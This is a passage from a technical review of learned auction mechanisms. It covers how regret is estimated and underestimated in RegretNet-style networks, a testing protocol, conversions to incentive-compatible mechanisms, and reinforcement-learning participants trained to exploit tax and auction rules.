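where P is mean revenue and R is total regret under the misreporter's current lies. This formula has no penalty weights to tune. Its basis is a theorem for auctions with a single bidder: a designer can turn any auction with revenue P and regret R into one with no regret and revenue of at least (√P − √R)². An auction with revenue of 1.00 and regret of 0.01 therefore guarantees 0.81, while one with revenue of 1.01 and regret of 0.02 guarantees only about 0.75. Rahme and colleagues describe the extension to several bidders as a major open problem, but the formula worked well in their experiments.

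The misreporter reduces the computation needed for training, but R is still an estimate. It falls when the auction improves, but also when the misreporter doesn't adapt quickly enough to changes in the auction.

RegretFormer, which Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, proposed, changes both the network and the trade-off. Its attention layers compare each bid with the other bids for the same item and with the same bidder's bids for other items. The designer sets a regret budget B, such as 0.1 per cent of revenue, and after every training step the program adjusts the penalty λ on regret:

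λ ← max(0, λ + c(log(R/P) − log B))

Here R is total estimated regret, P is revenue and c sets how fast the penalty changes. λ rises when regret exceeds the budget and falls when regret is below it, so that training again gives more weight to revenue. The budget starts at 1 per cent and tightens over the first two-thirds of training, because a tight budget at the start can trap the network in an auction with low regret and low revenue. With a final budget of 0.1 per cent, RegretFormer earned 6.121 from three bidders and ten items, while RegretNet earned 5.59.

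The budget limits only the regret that the search finds. The search took 50 steps in training and 1,000 in the final test. When Ivanov and colleagues gave RegretNet a budget of 0.01 per cent in the same auction, its estimated regret was 0.9 times the budget in training and 3.71 times in the final test.

They also ran two checks on whether RegretFormer's extra revenue came from a misreport search that worked badly on the new network. In one, they tried misreports found against other networks on RegretFormer. In the other, they trained simpler networks to imitate RegretFormer, searched for misreports against the imitations, and tried those on the original. Neither check raised its estimated regret by much. With three bidders and ten items, for example, misreports found against an imitation raised it from 0.00238 to 0.00258.

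Misreports borrowed from another network can show that a search has missed profitable lies. They did so for EquivariantNet, an earlier network that treats all bidders and items alike, when Ivanov and colleagues trained it on auctions of several sizes. But every misreport in these checks came from a search with a step size of 0.1, so the checks could easily miss lies that only smaller steps would reach.

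### The same networks under different searches

You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, tested these networks again, along with CITransNet, which also takes descriptions of the bidders and items as input. CITransNet comes from *A Context-Integrated Transformer-Based Neural Network for Auction Design* (2022), which reports regret below 0.001 even with numbers of bidders or items that were not in its training. You and colleagues worked from the official code and found that the four networks came with very different test settings:

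| Network | Starting bids L | Steps R | Step size η | Total steps per bidder and profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,000,000 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 | 90,000 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 | 20,000 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

Published regrets are therefore not comparable, since a network can look better because its test was weaker. To see how much this matters, You and colleagues tested three of the networks with one another's settings. They left out CITransNet because its valuations have a different distribution. With three bidders, ten items and valuations uniform between 0 and 1, estimated regret was:

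| Network tested | With RegretNet's settings | With ALGnet's settings | With RegretFormer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

No settings were best for every network. With ALGnet's settings, the search found the least regret in RegretNet and ALGnet, but by far the most in RegretFormer. You et al. attribute this to ALGnet's smaller step size. A larger step of 0.1 covers a tenth of the range of bids, so it can easily jump across a narrow range of profitable ones. The amount of computing doesn't explain the result, because RegretNet's settings take over twenty times as many steps as ALGnet's.

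If the steps are too small, the search may stop before it reaches the best misreport. Dütting et al. and Ivanov et al. use Adam, a gradient method in which one step usually moves a bid by no more than about η, however steep the slope. With η = 0.001, 300 steps move a bid by about 0.3 at most.

A second experiment fits this explanation. You and colleagues kept ALGnet's 300 starting bids and varied the number of steps. Estimated regret was 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300, 0.00389 after 500 and 0.00463 after 1,000, which is about enough steps for a bid to cross the whole range. Another 1,000 steps raised it only to 0.00467. Using 1,000 starting bids instead of 300 then raised it to 0.00478, while the running time grew from 13.9 to 47.6 hours. For five bidders and ten items, the longest search took 216.9 hours, about nine days.

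### Changing one bid at a time

To avoid such long searches, You and colleagues begin with lies about a single item. For bidder i and item j, they keep the bidder's other bids truthful and try 1,000 evenly spaced values for item j. The largest gain is the single-item regret, regretᵢⱼ. It gives a lower bound on the bidder's full regret:

regretᵢ ≥ max over j of regretᵢⱼ

A bidder can choose to misreport only the value of item j, so the best of all bids gains at least as much as the best bid of that kind. This holds for every item, so the bidder's regret is at least the largest single-item regret. With ten items, calculating this lower bound takes 10,000 trial bids per bidder and profile, whereas a full grid with the same spacing has 10³⁰.

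We can tell that a search has failed, without knowing the true regret, if it finds less regret than this bound. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the bound was 0.00217, but the search with the original settings found only 0.00156. That search had therefore missed profitable lies about a single item, the simplest kind.

When the best lie changes several bids at once, the bound can be far too low. You and colleagues therefore also add up the single-item regrets for all items and call the sum item-wise regret. For ALGnet, this sum was at least as high as the best available estimate in all five auctions they tried. With three bidders and ten items, for instance, it was 0.00628, while the longest gradient search found 0.00472.

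But item-wise regret is not an upper bound on true regret. In the earlier example where the low prices apply only when both bids fall in their windows, the bidder gains nothing from either lie alone, so item-wise regret is 0 and true regret is 0.4. The sum can also be too high. If a bidder gets a single discount of 0.2 for lying about either of two items, item-wise regret counts it twice. You et al. acknowledge that the sum can be far too low, but they expect this only in networks far from strategyproof. A tester can't rely on that, because those are the most important networks to catch.

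They therefore use the single-item results only as starting points for a gradient search, which they call guided refinement. One starting bid combines the best lies for all the items. For each item, another starting bid contains the best lie for that item and the truth for the rest. The tester can also add three groups of k bids each: the combined lie with random noise, the truthful bid with random noise, and completely random bids. For RegretNet and ALGnet, You and colleagues set k to 0, which leaves 11 starting bids when there are ten items. For RegretFormer they needed k = 80, or 251 starting bids.

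On ALGnet, the guided search was fast and accurate. In three auctions with two items, it came within 0.00001 of the result of trying every bid on the grid, and with five bidders it took 0.15 hours instead of 86. With five bidders and ten items, it found a gain of 0.00525 in 1.19 hours, and the nine-day search found 0.00524. The only benchmark for the ten-item auctions was another gradient search, so both searches could have missed the same lies. With k = 0, the guided search would also miss the two-window fault, because no single-item lie gains anything and the search has no random starts.

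### How much regret the original tests missed

The guided search left RegretNet's estimate unchanged but raised the other two. For three bidders and ten items, You and colleagues report:

| Network | Regret, own settings | Regret, guided search | Increase | Revenue from truthful bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | none | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 3-fold | 5.55 |
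| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 71-fold | 6.18 |

The paper describes RegretFormer's increase as "over 40 times", but its numbers show a 71-fold increase. CITransNet's estimate rose about 20-fold, from 0.00024 to 0.00482, in an auction of the same size with different valuations.

ALGnet and RegretNet earn almost the same revenue here, so RegretNet, the older network, looks better when both are tested with the same search. With five bidders and ten items, ALGnet had seemed to have about half of RegretNet's regret (0.00248 against 0.00472). The guided search found 0.00519 and 0.00525, which removes nearly all of the difference. A trained misreporter may still save time in training, but these results provide no evidence that it produces auctions with less regret.

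RegretFormer's regret is large compared with what bidders gain by bidding truthfully. The ten items are worth at most 7.5 on average to the winners, even if each goes to the bidder who values it most. The auction collects 6.18 of this, which leaves truthful bidders at most 1.32 in total, or 0.44 each. If the figure of 0.3658 is an average per bidder, as in the earlier papers, the best misreport would increase a bidder's gain by more than 80 per cent. Truthful bidding is then a poor assumption, and the revenue calculated from it is unreliable.

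The regret budget didn't prevent this. With two bidders and two items, the guided search found regret of 0.02165 in a RegretFormer trained with a budget of 0.1 per cent, and 0.01831 in one trained with a budget of 0.01 per cent. Making the budget ten times tighter reduced regret by only 15 per cent, although regret had appeared to fall from 0.00059 to 0.00004 when measured under RegretFormer's own settings. Only the result for the tighter budget fits the claim in the paper's abstract that true regret can be several hundred times the reported figure.

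RegretFormer's original test took large steps from a single starting point, which helps explain why it missed so much regret, but not why RegretFormer's regret was so high. RegretNet's training used the same step size and fewer steps, and its regret stayed low. Perhaps attention layers can represent sharper rules, with profitable bids that the training search rarely reaches, but You and colleagues don't test this.

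The RegretFormer figure is worth checking. You and colleagues start from a regret of 0.00517 under RegretFormer's own settings, nearly three times the 0.00179 that Ivanov and colleagues published, so the two teams probably did not test identical networks. The guided search also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to bids between 0 and 1, which pushes at least two in five of them out of range. You and colleagues say their search moves these bids back into range. If it didn't, some of the measured gains would come from bids the auction doesn't accept. However, searching with ALGnet's settings found regret of 0.144 in the same network without any added noise.

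The auction with two bidders and two items is the easiest to check because a computer can try every bid on the grid. You et al. did this for ALGnet but report no such test for RegretFormer. An and Du cite the finding in their review without rerunning the test, and they list weak searches among the typical failures of auctions like RegretNet. The case against ALGnet's original settings is stronger because the single-item bound, the longest random search and the guided search all contradict them.

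### A test protocol

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who has to test a learned auction:

1. Test the exact network that will run, on profiles that were not in its training data. Decide which bids the auction accepts and check that every misreport is one of them.
2. Train a small version with one or two items, try every bid on a grid, and confirm that the gradient search finds the same regret.
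3. On the full auction, calculate the single-item regrets for every bidder and profile. If a later search finds less than the largest of them, that search has failed.
4. Run gradient searches from the truthful bid, from the single-item lies, from their combination and from random bids. Use several step sizes, such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, with enough steps at each size for a bid to cross the whole range.
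5. For each profile, keep the best misreport from any of these searches. Double the number of random starts, and then the number of steps, until the estimate stops rising.
6. Report the mean, the 99th percentile and the largest gain, together with all the settings. Publish the misreports as well, because anyone with the network can check a misreport by running the auction twice, once with the lie and once with the truth.

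Two changes make the search more effective with little extra work. You et al. choose among the bids at which their searches end, but a large step can carry a search past a better bid, so the program should record the best bid found at any step. Results from different step sizes should also be combined by keeping the largest gain for each profile, since one search may succeed where another fails. The average of these gains is still a lower bound, and it is at least as high as the average from any single search.

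The tail matters because very different auctions can have the same mean regret. A mean of 0.001 could come from a gain of 0.001 in every auction, which few bidders would bother to pursue, or from a gain of 0.1 in one auction out of a hundred. A bidder who can recognise those auctions has good reason to lie in them. Test profiles can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one profile in 100,000, a test with 10,000 profiles has about a 90 per cent chance of including no affected profiles. A tester can look for such cases by searching over valuations as well as bids, moving towards profiles where lying is most profitable. This search can show how bad the auction can get, but not how often.

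A stable estimate means only that this kind of search has stopped finding better misreports. An and Du caution that even a stronger search depends on the attacker it assumes. If the ten-item version of the earlier auction charged the low prices only when all ten bids fell in their windows, the estimate would almost certainly stay at zero however many random starts a computer could run. Ruling out such a fault requires certified regret, an upper bound that a solver has proved.

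## From a participant's gain to the designer's loss

Even when a participant can gain little by misreporting, so that regret is small, the designer can lose a lot. Suppose a seller offers an item at 0.99 to a bidder who values it at 1. A truthful bidder buys it and gains 0.01. Because of a fault in the learned rule, one false report lets the bidder pay 0.005 for a 2 per cent chance of getting the item. That chance is worth 0.02 to them, so they gain 0.015. Regret is only 0.005, but the false report cuts the seller's revenue from 0.99 to 0.005.

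The loss is so large because the honest offer leaves the bidder almost no gain. Someone who pays 0.99 for an item worth 1 gains only 0.01, so even a poor alternative can tempt them away. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives an example without a lottery. A bidder is equally likely to be any of 100 kinds. Ninety-nine kinds value a basic package at 1 and pay 1. The last kind values a premium package at 10 and pays 10, but values the basic package at 1.01. By posing as one of the others, this bidder gains 0.01, and the seller gets 1 instead of 10.

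A trained network shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Curry and colleagues trained one for a single bidder and two items, with valuations uniform between 0 and 1. It earned 0.593 from truthful bids, and their solver proved that the bidder could gain no more than 0.019 by misreporting, on average in the cases they tested. If the bidder always picks the most profitable report, a strategyproof auction could have produced the same result, and no strategyproof auction earns more than 0.550 here. The seller would therefore lose at least 0.043, more than twice the bidder's gain. The revenue figure's sampling error, about 0.007, is too small to explain the difference.

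### A discount that limits the loss from one bidder

With a single bidder, the seller can turn an approximately truthful mechanism into a strategyproof one and limit the loss of revenue. Gonczarowski and Weinberg (2018), in *The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization*, prove this and trace the idea to the computer scientist Noam Nisan, around 2005. The seller does three things:

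1. List every outcome that some report can produce, with its price.
2. Cut every price by the same fraction d.
3. Give the bidder whichever outcome on the new list is best for the valuation they report.

Step 3 makes the mechanism strategyproof, because the bidder has no reason to mislead a program that already picks their favourite. The discount protects the revenue, because it takes more money off expensive outcomes than off cheap ones. Suppose the truthful outcome originally cost p and some cheaper outcome cost q. If regret is at most ε, the bidder preferred the cheaper outcome by at most ε. The discount makes the truthful outcome better by dp and the cheaper one by only dq. The bidder therefore switches only if

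d(p − q) ≤ ε, which means p − q ≤ ε/d

So a switch costs the seller at most ε/d in the original prices. If R is the original revenue from truthful bids, the new revenue is at least

(1 − d)(R − ε/d)

A larger discount gives away more money on every sale but limits how much the seller can lose when a buyer switches. Gonczarowski and Weinberg set the discount d to √ε, which guarantees revenue of at least (1 − √ε)(R − √ε).

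In the opening example, ε is 0.005 and d is about 0.071. The item now costs 0.92, so the bidder gains 0.08 by buying it and about 0.015 by taking the faulty offer. The bidder returns to the first offer, and the seller earns 0.92, which is more than the 0.854 the formula guaranteed. If the seller knew about the fault, a discount of about 0.5 per cent would be enough, but the larger discount also covers faults that nobody has found.

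The guarantee is highest when d is √(ε/R), which gives (√R − √ε)². Rahme and colleagues built ALGnet's training loss from this formula. Since the argument works separately for each valuation, ε can be the mean regret rather than the worst case, but it has to be the true regret. If a search has underestimated it, the converted mechanism is still strategyproof but may earn less than the formula gives. The program in step 3 also has to find the bidder's favourite among all the outcomes, which is as hard as finding the best misreport. If it fails to, the bidder can again gain by lying.

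### Why the discount fails with several bidders

Suppose two bidders each value a painting at 0.50, and under the learned rule the seller keeps it when both report 0.50. If only one of them reports 0.60, that bidder gets the painting for 0.49 and gains 0.01. If each bidder may choose the best outcome available against the other's truthful report, both choose the painting, but there is only one. The seller could enter 0.60 for both bidders, but the rule might then pick the winner at random and charge 0.59, an outcome neither bidder chose.

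*On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) points out that one bidder's new choice also changes the prices and incentives of the others, so discounts can destroy both truthfulness and revenue. The paper proposes a different conversion that aims for Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC), a weaker property than strategyproofness. Under BIC, truthful reporting is best on average over the other bidders' valuations if the others are truthful and their valuations come from a known distribution. A mechanism is ε-BIC if no bidder can gain more than ε on average by lying.

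The difference matters when measuring regret. Suppose two bidders' valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, and the bidder with the higher report wins and pays half that report. This auction is exactly BIC. But a bidder with a valuation of 0.8 who learns that the rival has reported 0.2 can report 0.21 and pay 0.105 instead of 0.40. Average regret is 0.125 per bidder, while revenue is only 0.333. The auction is safe only if bidders can't find out or predict one another's reports.

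### Conversions for several bidders

Daskalakis and Weinberg's conversion runs an extra auction for each bidder before the original mechanism:

1. Cut all the prices in the original mechanism by a fraction η.
2. Draw two groups of imaginary bidders from the distribution of the real bidder's valuations. The replicas compete with the real bidder, and the surrogates are for sale.
3. Calculate how much the real bidder and each replica would gain, on average over the other bidders' valuations, if each surrogate's valuation were their report.
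4. Sell the surrogates in a strategyproof auction, a version of the second-price auction for many items.
5. Enter the surrogate that the real bidder bought into the original mechanism in their place.

If a false report would help a bidder, the extra auction lets them buy it, so they don't need to lie. The other bidders face surrogates with the same distribution of valuations as real bidders, so their own incentives don't change. The bidders' choices can't conflict, because the original mechanism allocates the items only once, using the surrogates' reports.

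Apart from a small loss from rounding valuations, revenue is at least (1 − η)R − εT/η, where T is the largest number of items the mechanism can award. This bound has almost the same form as the one-bidder guarantee, and with η = √ε the loss is again of order √ε. Conitzer and colleagues note that the conversion can reduce welfare, for instance because a bidder who doesn't win a surrogate gets nothing.

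Step 3 is hard to carry out because the average covers every combination of the other bidders' valuations. Estimating it from samples isn't good enough, since even a small error can give bidders a reason to lie. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) gives a randomised procedure that assigns surrogates with suitable probabilities without calculating the averages. The procedure needs only samples from the distribution, and its running time grows with the number of possible valuations per bidder instead of the number of combinations. That number can still be far too large, since a bidder with ten possible values for each of ten items has 10 billion possible valuations.

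Conitzer and colleagues avoid surrogates and change the outcomes directly. For each bidder, they draw an arrow from one possible valuation to another whenever a bidder with the first valuation would do at least as well with the outcome meant for the second. If the arrows form a loop and the bidder would gain under at least one valuation on it, each valuation gets the next one's outcome and payment. If some valuations are more likely than others, the valuations exchange only part of their outcomes. These exchanges keep total revenue the same and don't reduce welfare. Once no such loops remain, the method lowers payments until nobody gains by lying.

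| Conversion | What it needs | Most revenue it can lose | Welfare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | One bidder | Order √ε | May fall | Strategyproof |
| Daskalakis and Weinberg | Distribution of valuations, limits on what bidders want | Order √ε | May fall | BIC |
| Cai and colleagues, from samples | Samples, and the option to leave any bidder out | Order n√ε | May fall | BIC |
| Cai and colleagues, any outcomes | Full distribution | Order nmε | No guarantee | BIC |
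| Conitzer and colleagues | Each bidder's average outcome and payment for every report | ε times the total number of possible valuations | Never falls | BIC |

Here n is the number of bidders and m is the largest number of possible valuations any bidder can have. All the methods for several bidders assume that the bidders' valuations are independent.

Preserving welfare exactly can cost the seller most of its revenue, as an example adapted from Conitzer and colleagues shows. A bidder is equally likely to be any of 100 kinds, and there are 100 outcomes. Kind 37 values outcome 37 at 37 cents and outcome 36 at a tiny fraction less, and the other kinds follow the same pattern. Each pays their full value, so average revenue is 50.5 cents. Every kind except the first can save a cent by taking the outcome below. To stop this without changing who gets what, the seller has to make outcome 2 nearly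 as cheap as outcome 1, then outcome 3 nearly as cheap as outcome 2, and so on, until everybody pays about 1 cent. If the seller does nothing and everyone takes the cheaper outcome, average revenue is still 49.5 cents and welfare hardly falls. The tiny difference in values is necessary because if they were equal, as in the original example, the seller could move everyone down one outcome without any loss of welfare.

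For networks such as RegretNet, these guarantees are too weak to be very useful. RegretNet's auction for two bidders and two items earned revenue of 0.878. Even if no bidder with any valuation could gain more than 0.001, Daskalakis and Weinberg's formula would guarantee revenue of only about 0.79, before rounding. To guarantee more than the 0.862 that a known strategyproof auction earns, the regret would have to be below about 0.00004. The actual loss may be much smaller than the formula allows, but researchers have mostly used the conversions to prove theorems. For example, *Simple Mechanisms for a Subadditive Buyer and Applications to Revenue Monotonicity* (2015) uses Daskalakis and Weinberg's method in a proof but never runs it.

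A designer who wants full strategyproofness may have to accept a loss that doesn't shrink with ε. Conitzer and colleagues describe an auction with two bidders and two items, each worth 1 or 2 to each bidder with equal probability. An ε-BIC auction earns slightly more than 3.1875, while the best strategyproof auction earns 3.125. This example uses ε-BIC, which averages a bidder's regret over the other bidders' valuations. The paper leaves open whether an auction with low regret in RegretNet's sense, where the bidder knows the other reports, can always be made strategyproof with no loss of welfare and little loss of revenue.

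### What to report besides regret

The one-bidder discount needs only a limit on mean regret, which can be small even when a few lies are very profitable. The conversions for several bidders, though, generally need a limit on regret that holds for every valuation. Conitzer and colleagues' method also works with mean regret when all valuations are equally likely, but they prove that when valuations aren't equally likely, no conversion can always preserve welfare and keep the revenue loss small. In their example, a very rare kind of bidder has a large regret. Lowering the price for that kind makes its outcome attractive to a common kind, whose price then has to fall too, and so on.

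A tester should report regret as a share of both the item's value and the bidder's gain from bidding truthfully. In the opening example, a regret of 0.005 is half a per cent of the item's value, which makes the lie look trivial. But the bidder has a stronger motive to lie than that figure suggests, because lying raises the bidder's gain by 50 per cent.

The most useful figure for the designer is revenue after participants respond. A tester can estimate it with little extra work:

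1. For each test profile, take the best misreport that the search found for each bidder.
2. Run the auction with one bidder's misreport at a time, then with all of them together, and add up the payments.
3. Where several misreports are almost equally profitable, use the one that costs the designer most.
4. Repeat this with different shares of bidders misreporting.
5. Compare the results with the revenue of the best strategyproof auction available.

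If the designer's goal is welfare rather than revenue, the tester should measure welfare in the same runs, using true valuations. These figures don't predict where bids will settle, because each misreport is a response to truthful rivals. To find that out, the tester has to train the bidders against one another.

### Who bears the loss

Sometimes a participant's lie harms another participant but not the designer. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, a seller has two items, and only bidder 1 knows which is better. Bidder 1 values the better item at 1 + ε and the other at 1. Bidder 2 values the better item at 2 and the other at nothing. The seller asks bidder 1 which is better, sells that one to bidder 2 for 2, and sells the other to bidder 1 for 1. By lying, bidder 1 gets the better item for the same price and gains ε, while bidder 2 pays 2 for something worthless. Regret is only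 ε and the seller still collects 3, so a tester who checked only regret and revenue would miss the harm. No conversion can fix this without losing revenue, because any exactly BIC mechanism earns about 0.5 less.

Boston's school assignment shows how this can happen when only some participants know how to strategise. Until 2005, the city filled each school first with pupils who had ranked it first, and considered second choices only for the places left over. Suppose three schools have one place each, and Dana, Eli and Fay all prefer North to Park and Park to Hill. Dana has priority at North, and Eli has priority over Fay at Park. If all three families rank the schools truthfully, Dana gets North, Eli gets Park and Fay gets Hill. If Fay's family ranks Park first instead, Fay gets Park in the first round. Eli doesn't get into North, finds Park full and ends up at Hill. All three places are filled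 either way, so counting filled places would not reveal the harm to Eli.

Some Boston parents met to discuss such strategies, while others simply listed the schools they liked. In 2005 the city adopted a rule called deferred acceptance, under which places stay provisional until the end. Eli's priority would then still get him into Park after North turned him down, and Fay's family would gain nothing by lying. City officials argued that this protected families who didn't strategise. The economists Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez later showed that families who strategise well can do at least as well under the old rule as under the new one, because under the old rule truthful families effectively lose their priority to strategic ones. A learned mechanism could have the same effect if large advertisers can afford to search for misreports and small ones can't. A tester can check for this by letting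 one group misreport while the others stay truthful, and reporting each group's gains and losses separately.

### Does the cost of searching protect the designer?

The usual defence of small regret, which Meituan's team also makes, is that finding a profitable lie takes more effort than the gain justifies. There is some evidence for this when people choose their own bids. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, a 2016 study of repeated auctions, found that players still had regret of around 15 per cent towards the end, even though the second half alone had 750 auctions. The study measured regret by comparing a player's results with those of the best fixed bid in hindsight. It therefore shows that people don't always find the best bid, but not that they give up and bid truthfully.

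Programs can search more persistently. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) describes learning algorithms that guarantee a program will do at least as well, on average over enough rounds, as if it had always repeated the single action that worked best against the other players' actual moves. Such a program doesn't need to understand the auction. Conitzer and colleagues warn that repeated participation can make a profitable lie easy to find, even if it gains little each time. A gain of half a cent per auction is worth 5,000 dollars over a million auctions.

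How long the search takes depends on what the bidder can see. Suppose a bidder compares two ways of bidding by trying each in live auctions, and results vary from auction to auction with a standard deviation of 0.3. For a gain of 0.01 to be twice its standard error, the bidder needs about 7,200 auctions for each way of bidding. For a gain of 0.001, the bidder needs about 720,000, and the platform may retrain the auction before then. So low regret provides some protection against a bidder who can only observe results, but much less against someone with a copy of the network, who can test misreports without placing any bids.

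A designer also has to weigh the revenue that tolerating regret can add against the revenue it can lose. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2021) gives an upper bound on the gain for a seller with one buyer. If revenue falls off smoothly on both sides of the best price, allowing regret of ε raises revenue by at most a constant times ε^(2/3), which is 0.01 times that constant when ε is 0.001. The loss can be almost all of the revenue. In the opening example, if many such bidders get the same offer, the discounted price of 0.92 earns more than the original rule once about 7 per cent of them find the faulty report. They don't all have to search for it themselves. Boston's parents shared what they had learned, and a company that bids for many advertisers could use one misreport for all of them.

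## Training participants to exploit mechanisms with repeated play

In a single auction, an attack is one false bid, but under a tax or a rule for sharing a common fund, participants act many times, and an attack can be a long sequence of actions that each look ordinary. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates workers who each act 1,000 times over ten tax years. Even if a worker could only move in four directions, there would be more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences. A tester can't try them all, but can train a participant by reinforcement learning, which needs only the payoff from each attempt.

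### Freezing the mechanism

The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the mechanism, so that its rules no longer change in response to what participants do.
2. Train a full set of participants under it, each for their own payoff, until their behaviour settles. Record each participant's average payoff and the value of the designer's goal. This is ordinary play.
3. Freeze every participant except one. Train that one for its own payoff, from several random starting points and for much longer than in step 2.
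4. Train another participant in its place to harm the designer's goal.
5. Run both attackers in new episodes and compare the results with ordinary play. The attacker's gain is its payoff minus the payoff it had in ordinary play, and the designer's loss is the fall in the designer's goal.
6. Let the other participants adapt to the attacker and measure again. Then repeat the attack with two or more participants who learn at the same time.

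For step 4, a tester can use a reward from Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − Q·r₀

Here rᵢ is the participant's ordinary payoff, r₀ is the designer's, and Q is the weight the attacker puts on doing harm. With Q = 0 the attacker is purely selfish. By raising Q in stages, the tester can measure how much of its own payoff an attacker must give up for each unit of damage. Damage that an attacker can cause with almost no loss of payoff is a greater worry than damage that requires a ruinous loss.

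The attacker may gain in step 5 for reasons other than a flaw in the mechanism. It has trained for longer than the others, so it may just be more skilled. For example, it may have learned to build houses faster, which raises its income but also total production. To check for this, the tester should train the ordinary participants for equally long, or see whether the attacker gains as much under a simple alternative such as a flat tax. The attacker may also have learned to exploit the frozen participants, for instance one who always sells wood too cheaply. If so, most of the gain should disappear when the tester puts the attacker among newly trained participants.

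### What a failed attack shows

If the attacker gains nothing, the tester knows only that this training method did not find an exploit with this much computation. Like estimated regret, the result is a lower bound on what a participant could gain.

Attacks on game-playing programs show how much such results can vary. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained programs to play Laser Tag, a simple two-player game on a grid, and then trained adversaries against each frozen program. Some programs resisted and others didn't, although they differed only in their random starting points. On average, the adversaries also got worse after about 20 million training steps, so a tester should keep the best version from any point in training. In a second game, Simple Push, the attack failed completely until Czempin and Gleave added a channel for the players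 to send each other meaningless signals. The channel changed nothing else in the game, but it gave an adversary more ways to confuse its victim.

Repeated runs help, just as more random starts do in an auction search. The tester doesn't know how likely each run is to find an exploit, but can get some idea by planting a loophole, such as a large refund for anyone whose yearly income falls between 40 and 41 coins. If the attacker can't find the planted loophole, its failure to find others is little evidence that none exist.

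More training can't reveal an exploit that the simulation leaves out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the AI Economist's ranking of taxes assumes that people respond only through the modelled actions. The simulated workers can move, gather materials, trade and build, but they can't hide income or emigrate, so an attacker trained in this simulation will never discover tax evasion.

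### Workers who move income between tax years

The AI Economist provides the closest evidence on learned mechanisms, although nobody trained its workers as attackers. Its planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every year, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. High earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their total tax.

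This works when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total. A worker who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50 + 20 = 70. If the rates are swapped, the steady worker pays 40 and the alternating worker pays 70.

The results fit this arithmetic. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the study, found the behaviour under the learned tax and the Saez tax, which comes from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Both set lower rates on some high incomes. The paper did not find the behaviour under a version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

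They also report that the learned tax did well in spite of this behaviour. With four workers, it beat the Saez tax by more than 8 per cent on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes, and by more than 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten workers, the advantages were 2 and 8.6 per cent. But these figures compare different taxes, with workers adapting to each, so they don't show how much income shifting lowered the planner's objective. Zheng and colleagues measured the participants' gain by calculating how much less tax the workers paid than if they had earned the same total evenly. To find the designer's loss, a tester would have to run the same tax with workers who can't shift income. The planner and workers also learned together, so the final tax already reflects some of this behaviour. A worker who trained for longer against the frozen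 tax might find more ways to exploit it.

For the 2020 version, the researchers recruited players online, put them in groups of four, and paid them according to their results in the game. Some players blocked others from reaching materials or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had never learned to do. The researchers attribute the difference partly to trade, which they had removed from the human version because no trading interface was easy enough to use. A simulated worker can profit by buying wood from a neighbour, so it has less reason to shut the neighbour out. A small change between training and use can therefore make a new attack worthwhile.

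With human players, the learned tax did about as well as the Saez tax on equality multiplied by productivity, and better on the measure that favours low incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal". The results may also understate the damage from blocking. The researchers dropped 14 of 125 episodes because production was below 1,000 coins, mainly to exclude players who had connection problems or did nothing. But blocking also lowers production, so the dropped episodes may have included the worst sabotage.

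### Bidders who learn to keep prices low

Training one attacker against fixed rivals would miss an exploit that needs two participants to adapt to each other. One example is the collusion in the simulations that Tacchetti and colleagues cite, which was more common in repeated first-price auctions than in second-price ones. The economists Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz ran these simulations with bidders that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. In its simplest version, the program keeps an estimate Q(b) of what each bid b earns. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and after each auction it updates the estimate for the bid it made:

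Q(b) ← Q(b) + α(payoff − Q(b))

where α sets how strongly the latest result counts. Nobody had told these bidders to cooperate.

A small example shows why the payment rule matters. Two bidders each value an item at 10, bid in whole numbers, and win half the time if their bids are equal. In a first-price auction, each gains 0.5 on average if both bid 9, and 4.5 if both bid 1. When bids are low, either bidder can gain more by bidding one more than the other, so the bids climb. But once the bids are near 9, the bidders risk little by experimenting, and if both try low bids at about the same time, they rediscover the higher payoff. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that the two can return to low bids together more easily because a bidder needs to beat the rival by only one step. In a second-price auction, a bidder whose rival bids 1 can bid 10, win every time and still pay only 1, so low bids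 have no lasting advantage.

The first-price auctions became more competitive when the bidders were also told the lowest bid that would have won. A tester should therefore give simulated participants exactly the information that real participants will receive, because extra information can hide a weakness as well as reveal one. The result shows that a seller can lose revenue to ordinary learning programs that were not instructed to attack, but both payment rules are hand-written, so it isn't evidence about learned auctions.

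### Democratic AI

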